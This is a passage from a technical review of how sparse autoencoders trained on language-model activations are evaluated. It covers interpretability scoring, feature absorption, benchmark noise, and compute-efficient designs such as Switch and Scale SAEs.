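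Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in the answer, argues that such evaluations may underestimate SAE probes because they mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This objection is weak against this study, which tested both bad labels and shifted data, although only eight datasets had shifted versions. Kantamneni and colleagues say that SAEs may still be useful for other tasks.

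Karvonen and colleagues accept that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks. They keep sparse probing to test whether an SAE has isolated a concept in a few latents, without claiming that SAEs are the best way to detect it. This is reasonable for comparing one SAE with another. It doesn't help someone who only wants to detect a concept they can already label, because logistic regression on the raw activations usually does that at least as well and requires no SAE training. More efficient SAE training matters to people who want something else from the latents, such as finding concepts that nobody has labelled.

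## Interpretability scores

Probing covers only concepts that somebody has labelled. Automated interpretability scoring needs no labels, so researchers can apply it to any latent that fires.

### How automated scoring works

One language model, the explainer, reads texts that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description such as "words for family members". A second model, the judge, uses the description to predict which of a set of new texts activate the latent. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions, and the SAE's score is the mean over its latents.

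SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) scores 1,000 randomly chosen live latents per SAE, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Each latent has 14 test texts of 128 tokens. Two are the texts that activate it most strongly, two are sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten are random.

If the judge picks three of the four activating texts and wrongly picks one random text, it classifies 3 + 9 = 12 of the 14 texts correctly, and the latent scores 12/14, or 0.86. If the judge answered "no" every time, the latent would still score 10/14, or 0.71, provided it fires on none of the random texts. A score of 0.71 on SAEBench may therefore mean that the description was useless. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 activating and 50 random texts, so answering "no" every time would give a score of 0.50, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

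### Precision and recall

A description can fail on recall, the share of the latent's activations that it predicts, or on precision, the share of its predictions that are correct. Gao and colleagues cite a latent from earlier OpenAI work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" got a high score despite its low precision. It has high recall, but it also covers every other use of the word.

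SAEBench's test would probably miss this too. Suppose 1% of random texts contain "stop", and a tenth of those contain one of the two phrases. The judge gets all four activating texts right. On average, only 0.09 of the ten random texts contain some other use of "stop", so the expected score is above 0.99, even though the description's precision is 10%. Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

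One remedy is to use harder negative examples. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024), in Anthropic's informal research notes *Circuits Updates*, use pairs of sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm. They take a latent that fires on one sentence but not the other, show Claude examples of texts that activate it, and ask Claude which of the two sentences it fires on. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. This test catches, for example, a latent that seems to represent flowers but fires on a description of one kind of flower and not another.

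Gao and colleagues instead measured precision directly, with simpler explanations. Simulating latents with GPT-4 on enough text would have been extremely expensive, so they used Neuron to Graph (N2G), which describes a latent as a set of short token sequences with wildcards. For each activating text, N2G finds the shortest ending that still triggers the latent, then checks which of its tokens can be replaced without stopping the latent from firing. On GPT-2 small, explanations of TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of explanations of ReLU latents, and slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

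### What the mean hides

The mean score doesn't measure how many different patterns an SAE has learned. Suppose a baseline SAE and one trained with less compute both have 10,000 latents. In both, easy latents, which respond to a single word, score 0.95, and hard ones score 0.75. The SAE trained with less compute has learned fewer patterns, but it has two latents for each of its easy ones. The duplicates also score 0.95, so they can raise the mean without adding any new patterns.

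| | Baseline | Cheaper SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Easy latents | 4,000 | 6,000 (3,000 patterns, two copies each) |
| Hard latents | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Dead latents | 0 | 2,000 |
| Mean score over live latents | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Mean score with duplicates counted once | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Different patterns learned | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The SAE trained with less compute has the higher mean score but has learned half as many patterns. Removing the duplicates closes less than half of the gap in mean score, because the mean also rises when an SAE fails to learn hard patterns. The dead latents don't affect the mean because the test samples only live ones.

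Exact duplicates should be rare in an ordinary SAE, because a second copy takes up one of the few active latents without improving the reconstruction. They are a greater risk in SAEs made of separate experts, since each expert may learn its own copy. A simple check is to measure the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the most similar other direction, then average over all latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a high average as a sign that several latents carry the same information. If the duplicate latents in the example have a similarity of 1 and all other latents have a nearest neighbour at 0.3, the average is 0.30 for the baseline and 0.83 for the SAE trained with less compute.

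The mean interpretability score gives every latent equal weight, whether it fires on one token in ten or one in a million. An SAE may therefore get a high score from thousands of well-explained latents that together account for little of what the language model does.

### Rebuilding the activations from the explanations

Gao and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for coverage. They use each latent's explanation to simulate its activations, pass the simulated values through the decoder, splice the result into the language model and measure the loss. If s is the simulated value on a token and a is the true one, they multiply s by

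E[sa] / E[s²]

where E is the average over a training set of tokens. This is the scale that minimises the squared difference between the two.

Imprecise explanations score poorly on this measure. Suppose the "don't stop" latent fires at strength 5 whenever it is active, and its explanation predicts it on every "stop", though it is active on only one in ten. The scale is then 0.5, so the simulation gives a weak signal on every "stop" instead of a strong one where the latent is active, and it captures 10% of the latent's squared activation. For a latent that always fires at the same strength, this share is precision times recall. Gao and colleagues show one latent whose explanation has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another with 0.06 and 0.05. If these latents also fired at a constant strength, the simulations would capture 54% and 0.3%.

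The measure would also rank the two SAEs in the table more sensibly, because a second copy of an easy latent adds no information to the reconstruction, and missing a pattern that the model uses raises the loss.

With N2G explanations on GPT-2 small, the simulated latents explained more of the model than statistics on pairs of adjacent tokens did, and wider and sparser SAEs gave lower loss. But N2G can express only very simple patterns, so it penalises an SAE for latents that track meaning rather than wording. Written descriptions could fix this, but every latent would need one. For an SAE with 65,000 latents, that is 65 times as many as in SAEBench's sample. The judge would then have to predict how strongly each latent activates on every test token. With written descriptions, the measure probably takes too much compute for most efficiency studies.

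### Measuring feature absorption

Automated scores also miss feature absorption. In the earlier example, the latent for female words doesn't fire on "Lily", so the description "female words" is wrong about that name. The score rarely reflects this error because the name rarely appears in ten random texts. The separate "Lily" latent is very easy to describe, so absorption may even raise the mean score.

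Detecting absorption requires a general concept whose every instance is known. *A is for Absorption* uses the first letter of a token, since anyone can list all the tokens that start with S. SAEBench's version has three steps:

1. Train a logistic regression for each letter on the language model's activations. Its weights give the direction that represents "starts with S".
2. Find the SAE's main latents for the letter. The first is the best single latent for predicting it, and another joins if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This allows for a letter that the SAE has split between several latents.
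3. On test tokens that the logistic regression classifies correctly, measure how much of the letter's direction comes from the main latents and how much from others.

If the main latents account for all of the activation's component in that direction, the token's absorption score is 0. Otherwise it is

absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

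Suppose the token is "snake" and its activation has a component of 5 in the "starts with S" direction. The main latent contributes 1 to this component and a latent for snakes contributes 3, so the score is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. If 5% of tokens have this score and the rest score 0, the SAE's absorption is 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus this value, so that higher is better.

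The original measure also included a check that removing the absorbing latent changed the model's answers about spelling. Karvonen and colleagues dropped this check because it fails in later layers, where the model has already moved the information to another token. With their settings, any other latent that contributes in the letter's direction counts as absorbing, so small accidental overlaps add to the score.

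None of the Gemma Scope SAEs tested in *A is for Absorption* identified first letters as well as a linear probe, and tuning reduced absorption without removing it. In SAEBench, absorption fell as L0 rose. It got worse with width in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, while automated interpretability scores generally improved with width. Whether extra width is worth the compute therefore depends on which measure is used. A method that uses less compute may show less absorption only because it produces a narrower or denser SAE, so the comparison has to match both width and L0. The test also covers only spelling, and absorption in concepts with richer hierarchies could follow a different pattern.

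### Can the scores tell good SAEs from bad ones?

In another of the *Circuits Updates* notes, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues compare six SAE variants on a medium-sized language model, mostly with about 260,000 latents and 400 million training tokens. The newer variants all beat the standard design but scored about the same as each other. Templeton and colleagues conclude that their tests are probably too coarse to tell the newer variants apart.

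They chose the three metrics for this comparison because, on standard SAEs, the metrics improved as the training loss fell. This is reasonable if a lower loss means better latents, as their earlier experiments suggested. But metrics chosen this way are less likely to detect when a method lowers the loss while making the latents worse.

Partly random SAEs also score well. Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. It scored 0.88, against 0.90 for an unrestricted SAE. The restriction still leaves room to learn, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to the direction it would have learned without the restriction. The encoder, which determines when latents fire, was also free to learn. When they froze the encoder at random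 values instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. So the score can detect very bad latents, but restricting the decoder this way barely lowers it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 latents per SAE, a judge saw texts with some tokens marked and decided whether the marks matched the latent's description. In many settings, latents from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially for the larger models. As a control, they gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to nearly chance level.

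This is probably because a random network still preserves the identity of each token it reads, so an SAE can learn latents for single words, and these latents are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on one word has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but not in those of random ones.

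As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. In an efficiency comparison, both SAEs normally use the same trained model. However, a method that uses less compute could learn the single-word latents, miss the abstract ones and still match the baseline's score. Reporting the entropy of the latents alongside the score would help reveal this.

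Image models have a similar problem. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that existing metrics did not reliably separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. Their alternative matches groups of latents to attributes that people have labelled, then checks whether those latents respond when one attribute of an image changes. This test did separate trained from untrained SAEs, but like probing it covers only labelled concepts. Wider SAEs matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably when an attribute changed.

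### Are more interpretable SAEs more useful?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering, which means pushing a language model's activations along a latent's decoder direction to change what it writes. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six values of L0, all with about 16,000 latents. They took interpretability scores from SAEBench's test. To score steering, they had a language model rate the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria (expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently) and took the harmonic mean of the ratings.

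The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The correlation was weaker when L0 was held fixed, as it should be in efficiency comparisons. It was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160, and slightly negative at 520 and above. It averaged 0.17 over the six L0 levels, with an interval that included zero. These groups still mixed three language models, so they don't isolate the effect of the training method either.

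Many latents have little effect when amplified, so Wang and colleagues also selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. This isn't very surprising, since the interpretability score depends on when a latent activates, while steering uses only its decoder direction. A good description is still valuable in itself to someone who wants to interpret latents rather than steer with them.

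### What "equal interpretability" can support

If two SAEs have equal mean scores, a typical live latent is about as easy to describe in one as in the other, at least against random text. This supports the claim that the more efficient method hasn't filled the SAE with unreadable latents. Claiming that it has learned as much also requires reporting the number of live latents, the similarity between neighbours, the entropy over tokens, and absorption at equal width and L0.

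Equal interpretability scores mean little if the test couldn't have detected a difference, and scores also vary between repeat runs. A direct check is to train the baseline with a tenth of the compute and score it too. If it scores the same as the fully trained baseline, then matching that score with less compute doesn't show that a new method saves more than stopping the baseline early would.

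## Checking that a difference exceeds the noise

Scoring the same SAE twice usually gives slightly different scores, because most measures involve random choices, such as which texts to use and which latents to sample. Training adds more variation, since a second SAE trained the same way from different starting weights will have different latents. A difference between two methods' scores is informative only if it is larger than these sources of noise would produce.

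In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of the benchmark's sparse probing (both versions), spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP), RAVEL and automated interpretability tests.

### One SAE scored five times

Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, then for two SAEs scored once each

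smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Evaluation noise alone would produce a larger gap only 5% of the time. The √2 accounts for noise in both scores. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Test | Mean score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, average of its two parts | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
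| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| SAEBench sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SAEBench sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On TPP with 50 latents, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another for the difference to exceed the noise. RAVEL's noise is low partly because its score is an average of two parts. Each part varies by nearly 0.02 between runs, so the average can be this stable only if one part falls when the other rises.

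The thresholds are rough guides for other SAEs. Chanin says s varies between SAEs by up to about a factor of two, but the audit's tables contain larger differences. For TPP with 50 latents, s is 0.003 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.025 on a narrower SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

Averaging several evaluations lowers the threshold. The audit gives it as about 1.6s for three runs of each SAE and 1.0s for five, but these figures omit the √2 in its own formula, which gives 2.3s and 1.5s. The gap of 0.034 in single-latent probing described earlier, between two Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths, would fall just short of the threshold with a single run of each. Both scores are averages of five runs, however, so the gap exceeds even the corrected threshold of about 0.013, and evaluation noise is an unlikely explanation.

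### Variation between training runs

These thresholds don't account for variation between training seeds, because every run scored the same trained SAE. The gap between the two Gemma Scope SAEs is therefore real for that pair, but another pair with the same widths might have a different gap.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much an SAE's latents depend on its starting weights. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using different starting weights but the same data in the same order, and then matched the latents one-to-one to make the pairs as similar as possible. Only 42% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The overlap grew with longer training, so a method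 that saves compute by using fewer tokens may also produce less repeatable latents.

Reconstruction error barely changes between such runs. A finding by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* probably explains why: the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction. The rest contribute little and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. A test that relies on a single latent can vary more between runs, because that latent may not recur.

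To compare training noise with real differences between methods, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE for 300 million tokens, using three seeds for each variant. The variants differed only in how many inner groups of latents the loss used at each step, which ranged from one to four. The table splits the variance of each score into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same training run.

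| Measure | Between variants | Between seeds | Between snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| RAVEL, average | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Spliced-in loss | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| SAEBench sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| TPP, 50 latents | 5% | 17% | 78% |

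In simulations of pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 measures had a share above 20%: MSE, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the fraction of live latents, sae-probes with one latent and with five, and RAVEL's average. The three reconstruction scores are so closely related that they hardly count as separate evidence.

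Spliced-in loss and KL divergence did not pass, but this may understate their usefulness because the snapshot share includes real improvement during training as well as noise. The variants ranked similarly by KL divergence across the three seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. All these percentages are imprecise because there were only three seeds.

On SCR with 10 latents, and on single-latent sparse probing, a different variant won on each seed. That would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random, so it is weak evidence by itself. The variant with one inner group had the best MSE on every seed, while the variant with two inner groups had the best sae-probes score with five latents on every seed. Two of the most repeatable measures therefore ranked different variants first.

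### Scores during training

Chanin also trained four SAEs that differed much more: two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, one of each type with 50 active latents and one with 100. Each trained on 1.5 billion tokens, with 28 snapshots taken during training. A signal-to-noise ratio compares the spread between the four SAEs' average scores with how much each SAE's score fluctuates around its own trend.

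The ratio was 14.2 for MSE and for explained variance, which is MSE rescaled. It was 10.4 for KL divergence, 8.4 for spliced-in loss, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. MSE separated the SAEs most clearly partly because one had twice as many active latents as the other, which directly lowers the error. Two methods compared at equal L0 would probably be harder to tell apart.

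Two of the intervention scores, SCR and TPP, can fall as training proceeds. With 10 latents removed, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. TPP rose for all four SAEs when the test removed 10 latents or fewer, but fell for all four when it removed 50 or more. When a score falls with training, stopping early looks like an improvement. The test might be faulty, or longer training might really spread a concept over more latents. Deciding between these explanations requires an independent measure of quality.

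Chanin then checked how well the measures agreed on which SAEs were better. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs and 0.08 across the four similar Matryoshka variants. One would expect a value near zero if most measures were ranking the variants by noise, so the 0.08 doesn't show that the measures detect conflicting kinds of quality. Each correlation is also computed from only four SAEs.

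### Why low noise is not enough

A repeatable score can be unrelated to quality. The number of letters in an SAE's file name has no noise at all.

In a more realistic case from Chanin, the decoder directions of a trained SAE are shuffled, so every latent fires as before but adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In a reduced version of the tests, the shuffled SAE scored 0.881 on sae-probes and 0.790 on automated interpretability, the same as the intact one, because neither test uses the decoder. Its average RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A method that damaged the decoder could therefore match the baseline on the least noisy concept test, although the damage would show immediately in its MSE.

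MSE can mislead in other ways. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. About two-thirds of the features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can fire only when its more general parent does. Some features tend to occur together, and some features fire much more often than others.

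One design they tested, Matching Pursuit, chooses its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, its explained variance rose while its match to the true features got worse, evidently because it was using accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. For most of the SAEs, the variation across five training seeds was too small to see on the plots, so more seeds would only have confirmed the misleading ranking by explained variance.

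### Testing the measures on known features

Chanin also used the known features to test the measures themselves, training 35 SAEs on this artificial data, across five designs and seven values of L0, and creating artificial versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tasks. A trustworthy measure should generally give higher scores to SAEs that match the true features more closely.

Sparse probing scores mostly tracked how well the SAEs' learned directions matched the true ones, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for tasks involving features within the SAEs' capacity. But with 16 latents per probe, the test could not distinguish mediocre SAEs from good ones on single features. Almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

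SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents removed and −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with 10, it ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. These results make it more likely that SCR declined during training because the test is faulty. The evidence on TPP is more mixed. Its correlation was about zero with 10 latents and 0.60 with 500, but the score with 500 fell during training on a real model.

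Failing on artificial data is stronger evidence than passing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because every feature in it is a direction, which is the situation SAEs are designed for. The benchmark can't establish that a measure works on a language model, where features may not be directions and their number and relationships are unknown. It also can't test automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real text or a real language model.

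The results also depend on how the artificial data is made. The test by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier used random directions without a hierarchy. When feature frequencies varied in that test, Matryoshka SAEs recovered fewer than a tenth of the features, far behind TopK. Their success on *SynthSAEBench* may therefore depend on the hierarchy in its data, which their nested groups are meant to capture.

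### The smallest cost ratio a test can detect

The earlier formula for turning a lead in probing accuracy into a cost ratio also gives the smallest ratio a test can detect, with the smallest reliable difference in place of the lead:

smallest detectable cost ratio = 2^(smallest reliable difference / gain per doubling)

Suppose each doubling of compute raises the baseline's sae-probes score by 0.004. With five latents, the smallest reliable difference is 0.008, or two doublings, so a single run of each method can't detect a compute saving smaller than a factor of 4. A new method that halved the compute needed would usually look the same as the baseline.

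Even if the true ratio were 4, the measured ratio would exceed the threshold only about half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. The true ratio would have to be about 6 for the comparison to detect a saving four times out of five.

Training noise makes this worse. Suppose that scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.003, in addition to the evaluation noise of 0.002. The combined standard deviation is √(0.003² + 0.002²), or 0.0036. If we estimate the noise from five runs, as in the audit, the smallest detectable ratios are as follows.

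| Runs of each method | Evaluation noise only | Evaluation and training noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Each run in the last column has to be a separately trained SAE, because evaluating one SAE repeatedly doesn't reduce training noise. A sweep over L0 can provide some of these runs. If both methods are trained at six values of L0 and the gap is about the same at each, averaging the six gaps reduces the noise by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

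Some measures are too noisy for this to help much. A single run can reveal a twofold saving only if the gain per doubling is at least as large as the threshold, which is 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents, where the whole TPP score was only 0.094. By contrast, at the slope of the GPT-4 curve described earlier, a 1% error in excess MSE changes the cost ratio by only about 13%.

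Using many measures creates a different problem. If researchers compare two equally good SAEs on 34 measures, one or two of the gaps should exceed a 95% threshold by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the deciding measure before they see the results.

### The time evaluation takes

Evaluation time often limits replication. Karvonen and colleagues timed their tests on an RTX 3090 GPU, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

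| Test | Minutes per SAE | Setup minutes |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 45 | 45 |
| Feature absorption | 26 | 33 |
| Unlearning | 10 | 33 |
| Reconstruction and spliced-in loss | 9 | 0 |
| Automated interpretability | 9 | 0 |
| SCR | 6 | 22 |
| Sparse probing | 3 | 15 |
| TPP | 2 | 5 |
| Total as published | 110 | 152 |

The text of the same paper gives different totals, 65 minutes per SAE and 107 minutes for setup. These equal the table's totals without RAVEL, so the text was probably written before that test was added.

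Comparing two methods at six values of L0 with three training seeds each requires 36 SAEs. The full suite takes 110 minutes per SAE, so running it on all of them would take 66 hours plus setup. Measuring only reconstruction and spliced-in loss would take about five and a half hours. Chanin used about 84 GPU-hours to train the 16 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and another 500 to 650 GPU-hours to score their snapshots. It therefore makes sense to run the quick, repeatable measures on every SAE and the slow ones on a subset chosen in advance.

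### What a comparison should report

A reader can judge a claimed saving only if the comparison gives:

- the number of training seeds and evaluation seeds for each method, with the spread of scores across each;
- the range of L0, ideally several values between 20 and 200, and the L0 each SAE actually reached (for designs that can't set L0 directly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjust the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reaches its target);
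- the width of every SAE and how many of its latents are live;
- the number of training tokens, and whether both methods used the same data in the same order;
- the FLOPs counted, including whether the count assumes sparse kernels and whether it covers running the language model;
- the full curve of each measure against compute at each L0, including the measures on which the new method did worse.

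## Methods that cut compute per token, judged by each measure

With sparse kernels, nearly all the compute in a training step goes into the encoder's forward pass. Several designs reduce this work, either by calculating fewer values or by building many latents out of shared parts. The evidence for them is mostly about reconstruction error and is much less complete for other measures.

### How a Switch SAE works

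The Switch SAE of Mudide and colleagues sends each activation to one of N small TopK SAEs, the experts. Its router computes a probability for each expert, and only the most probable one processes the activation. If p is the winning probability and E is the chosen expert's output, the reconstruction is

x̂ = p × E(x − b) + b

where b is a learned offset. Choosing the top expert is an all-or-nothing step, which gives gradient descent no signal for improving the router. Multiplying by p supplies that signal, because a small change in p changes the reconstruction.

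Hardware is used best when every expert gets an equal share of the activations, so the training loss includes a balancing penalty:

penalty = N × Σ (share of activations sent to expert i) × (average probability of expert i)

With two experts and an even split, the penalty is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1, its usual minimum. If one expert gets 90% of the activations at an average probability of 0.8, the penalty is 2 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 1.48. The weight on this penalty had little effect on reconstruction error.

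### A tenfold saving at equal error

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 32 active latents, Switch SAEs often reached the same MSE as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, counting only the SAE's own training. When the total also includes running GPT-2 to produce the activations, with dense kernels and no reuse of activations, Switch SAEs use about 2.5 times less compute than TopK SAEs.

A Switch SAE also needed more latents in total than a TopK SAE to reach a given MSE, though the gap narrowed as both grew.

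At L0 values from 8 to 128, loss recovered led to the same conclusions as MSE: the Switch SAEs did better than TopK SAEs when FLOPs were matched and worse when width was matched. In the FLOP-matched runs, increasing the number of experts from 2 to 8 improved the results further. In the width-matched runs, which used 16 to 128 experts, the Switch SAEs were only slightly worse than TopK and mostly better than Gated and ReLU SAEs.

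### Why experts duplicate latents

All the latents active on a token must come from the same expert, but some features occur in every kind of text. If one expert handles legal documents and another handles recipes, both need a latent for commas, and the extra copy uses a latent that could have represented another feature.

Mudide and colleagues counted the latents whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of another latent. The TopK SAEs had essentially none. In Switch SAEs of the same width, 5 to 10% of latents met this threshold, with fewer at high L0. In a Switch SAE with 16 experts, every pair of experts was also more similar than two random blocks of latents from a TopK SAE.

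Near-exact copies of latents probably account for little of the lost quality. Gao and colleagues' fits of error against width suggest that losing a tenth of the latents should raise excess error by only 2 to 3%. But at layer 8, a Switch SAE with eight experts left roughly 18% more variance unexplained than a TopK SAE of the same width. The fits come from GPT-4 and may not hold for GPT-2, but the difference is large. Looser overlap between experts probably matters more, and so does routing, because the best latents for a token may be spread over several experts.

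### Same explained variance, different loss

The eight-expert comparison covers several sites and uses 64 active latents at each. The Switch SAEs have the same width as the TopK SAEs and use about an eighth of the compute per token.

| Site | FVE, TopK | FVE, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
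| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| GPT-2 layer 2, residual stream | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 layer 2, MLP output | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.701 |
| GPT-2 layer 2, attention output | 0.919 | 0.884 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |

At layer 2, the residual stream and the MLP output have identical FVE figures, but switching to the design that uses less compute reduces the recovered loss by 0.001 at the residual stream and by 0.187 at the MLP output. Judged by FVE alone, the switch would seem to do almost no harm at either site. A few huge activations may dominate the variance of the MLP output, as they do in many of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, which could explain why FVE misses the difference.

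Rounding makes comparisons of the FVE figures imprecise. At the layer 2 MLP output, the TopK SAE leaves between 0.05% and 0.15% of the variance unexplained, and the Switch SAE between 0.15% and 0.25%. The Switch SAE's error could be anywhere from almost the same as the TopK SAE's to five times as large, so a ratio calculated from these two numbers would be meaningless. At the layer 8 residual stream, the unexplained variance rose by between 9% and 29%. The missing loss (one minus loss recovered) may have risen by about a third or not at all.

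The score fell from 0.888 to 0.701, so the unrecovered loss grew 2.7-fold, and rounding hardly affects this. It is harder to know how much the increase matters, because the scores are relative to zero ablation and cannot be converted to nats without the raw losses. The table also does not report the spread across training seeds.

These figures also don't show whether the eightfold cut in compute was worth the loss in quality, because the table lacks the fair comparison, a TopK SAE with an eighth of the width. At the slopes Gao and colleagues measured, such an SAE would have 39 to 68% more excess error than the full-width one. The Switch SAE's 9 to 29% at layer 8 looks better, in line with the FLOP-matched results. At the layer 2 MLP output, however, its 2.7-fold rise in missing loss may well be worse than the narrow TopK SAE's would have been.

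### Interpretability and known concepts

On automated interpretability, FLOP-matched Switch SAEs scored about the same as TopK. With width matched, the judge was right more often for Switch SAEs than for TopK about texts that activated the latent, but wrong more often about texts that didn't. Mudide and colleagues suggest that Switch SAEs duplicate common features, and that these features are easy to recognise but also lead to false positives.

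A single average could hide this change or make it look like a loss. Suppose accuracy rises by 0.05 on activating texts and falls by 0.05 on the others. Average accuracy would stay the same on a test with equal numbers of each, but would fall by about 0.02 on SAEBench's test, which has four activating texts and ten random ones.

The Switch SAE paper reports no probing, absorption or intervention scores. Mudide and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated latents might complicate steering, and duplicates may also cause trouble for probing. If the router sends half of all French tokens to one expert and half to another, and each expert has its own latent for French, a probe that uses one latent and reads only the last token would miss about half the French texts. Averaging over a whole text would reduce the problem, since some tokens would probably reach each expert. An intervention that zeroed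 one of the two latents would leave the other in place.

### Scale SAE: several experts at once

In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) try to reduce duplication by activating two or more experts per token. Their Scale SAE keeps the k largest latents across all the activated experts, so a token can combine latents from different experts.

It also makes the encoder rows within each expert less similar. The method takes the average of an expert's encoder rows, multiplies each row's difference from that average by 1 + ω, and adds the average back. The value of ω is learned, and in the experiments it always ended up positive. For example, the rows (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.92. With ω = 1 they become (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4), with a similarity of 0.72. An ordinary encoder could learn the same rows, so the scaling changes how the SAE trains but not what it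 can represent.

The tests again used layer 8 of GPT-2, with 24,576 latents, only 768 of which had to be computed for each token. At L0 values of 32 to 128, the Scale SAE's MSE was 37 to 43% lower than that of the best competing design. Its interpretability scores were higher at every level of activation, and Xu and colleagues report 99% less redundancy than in earlier multi-expert SAEs. Most of the benefit came from going from one expert to two.

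The Scale SAE's large advantage in MSE shrinks when the measure is spliced-in loss. On biomedical questions, it recovered about as much loss as TopK. It was slightly behind with four or fewer active latents and ahead with eight or more.

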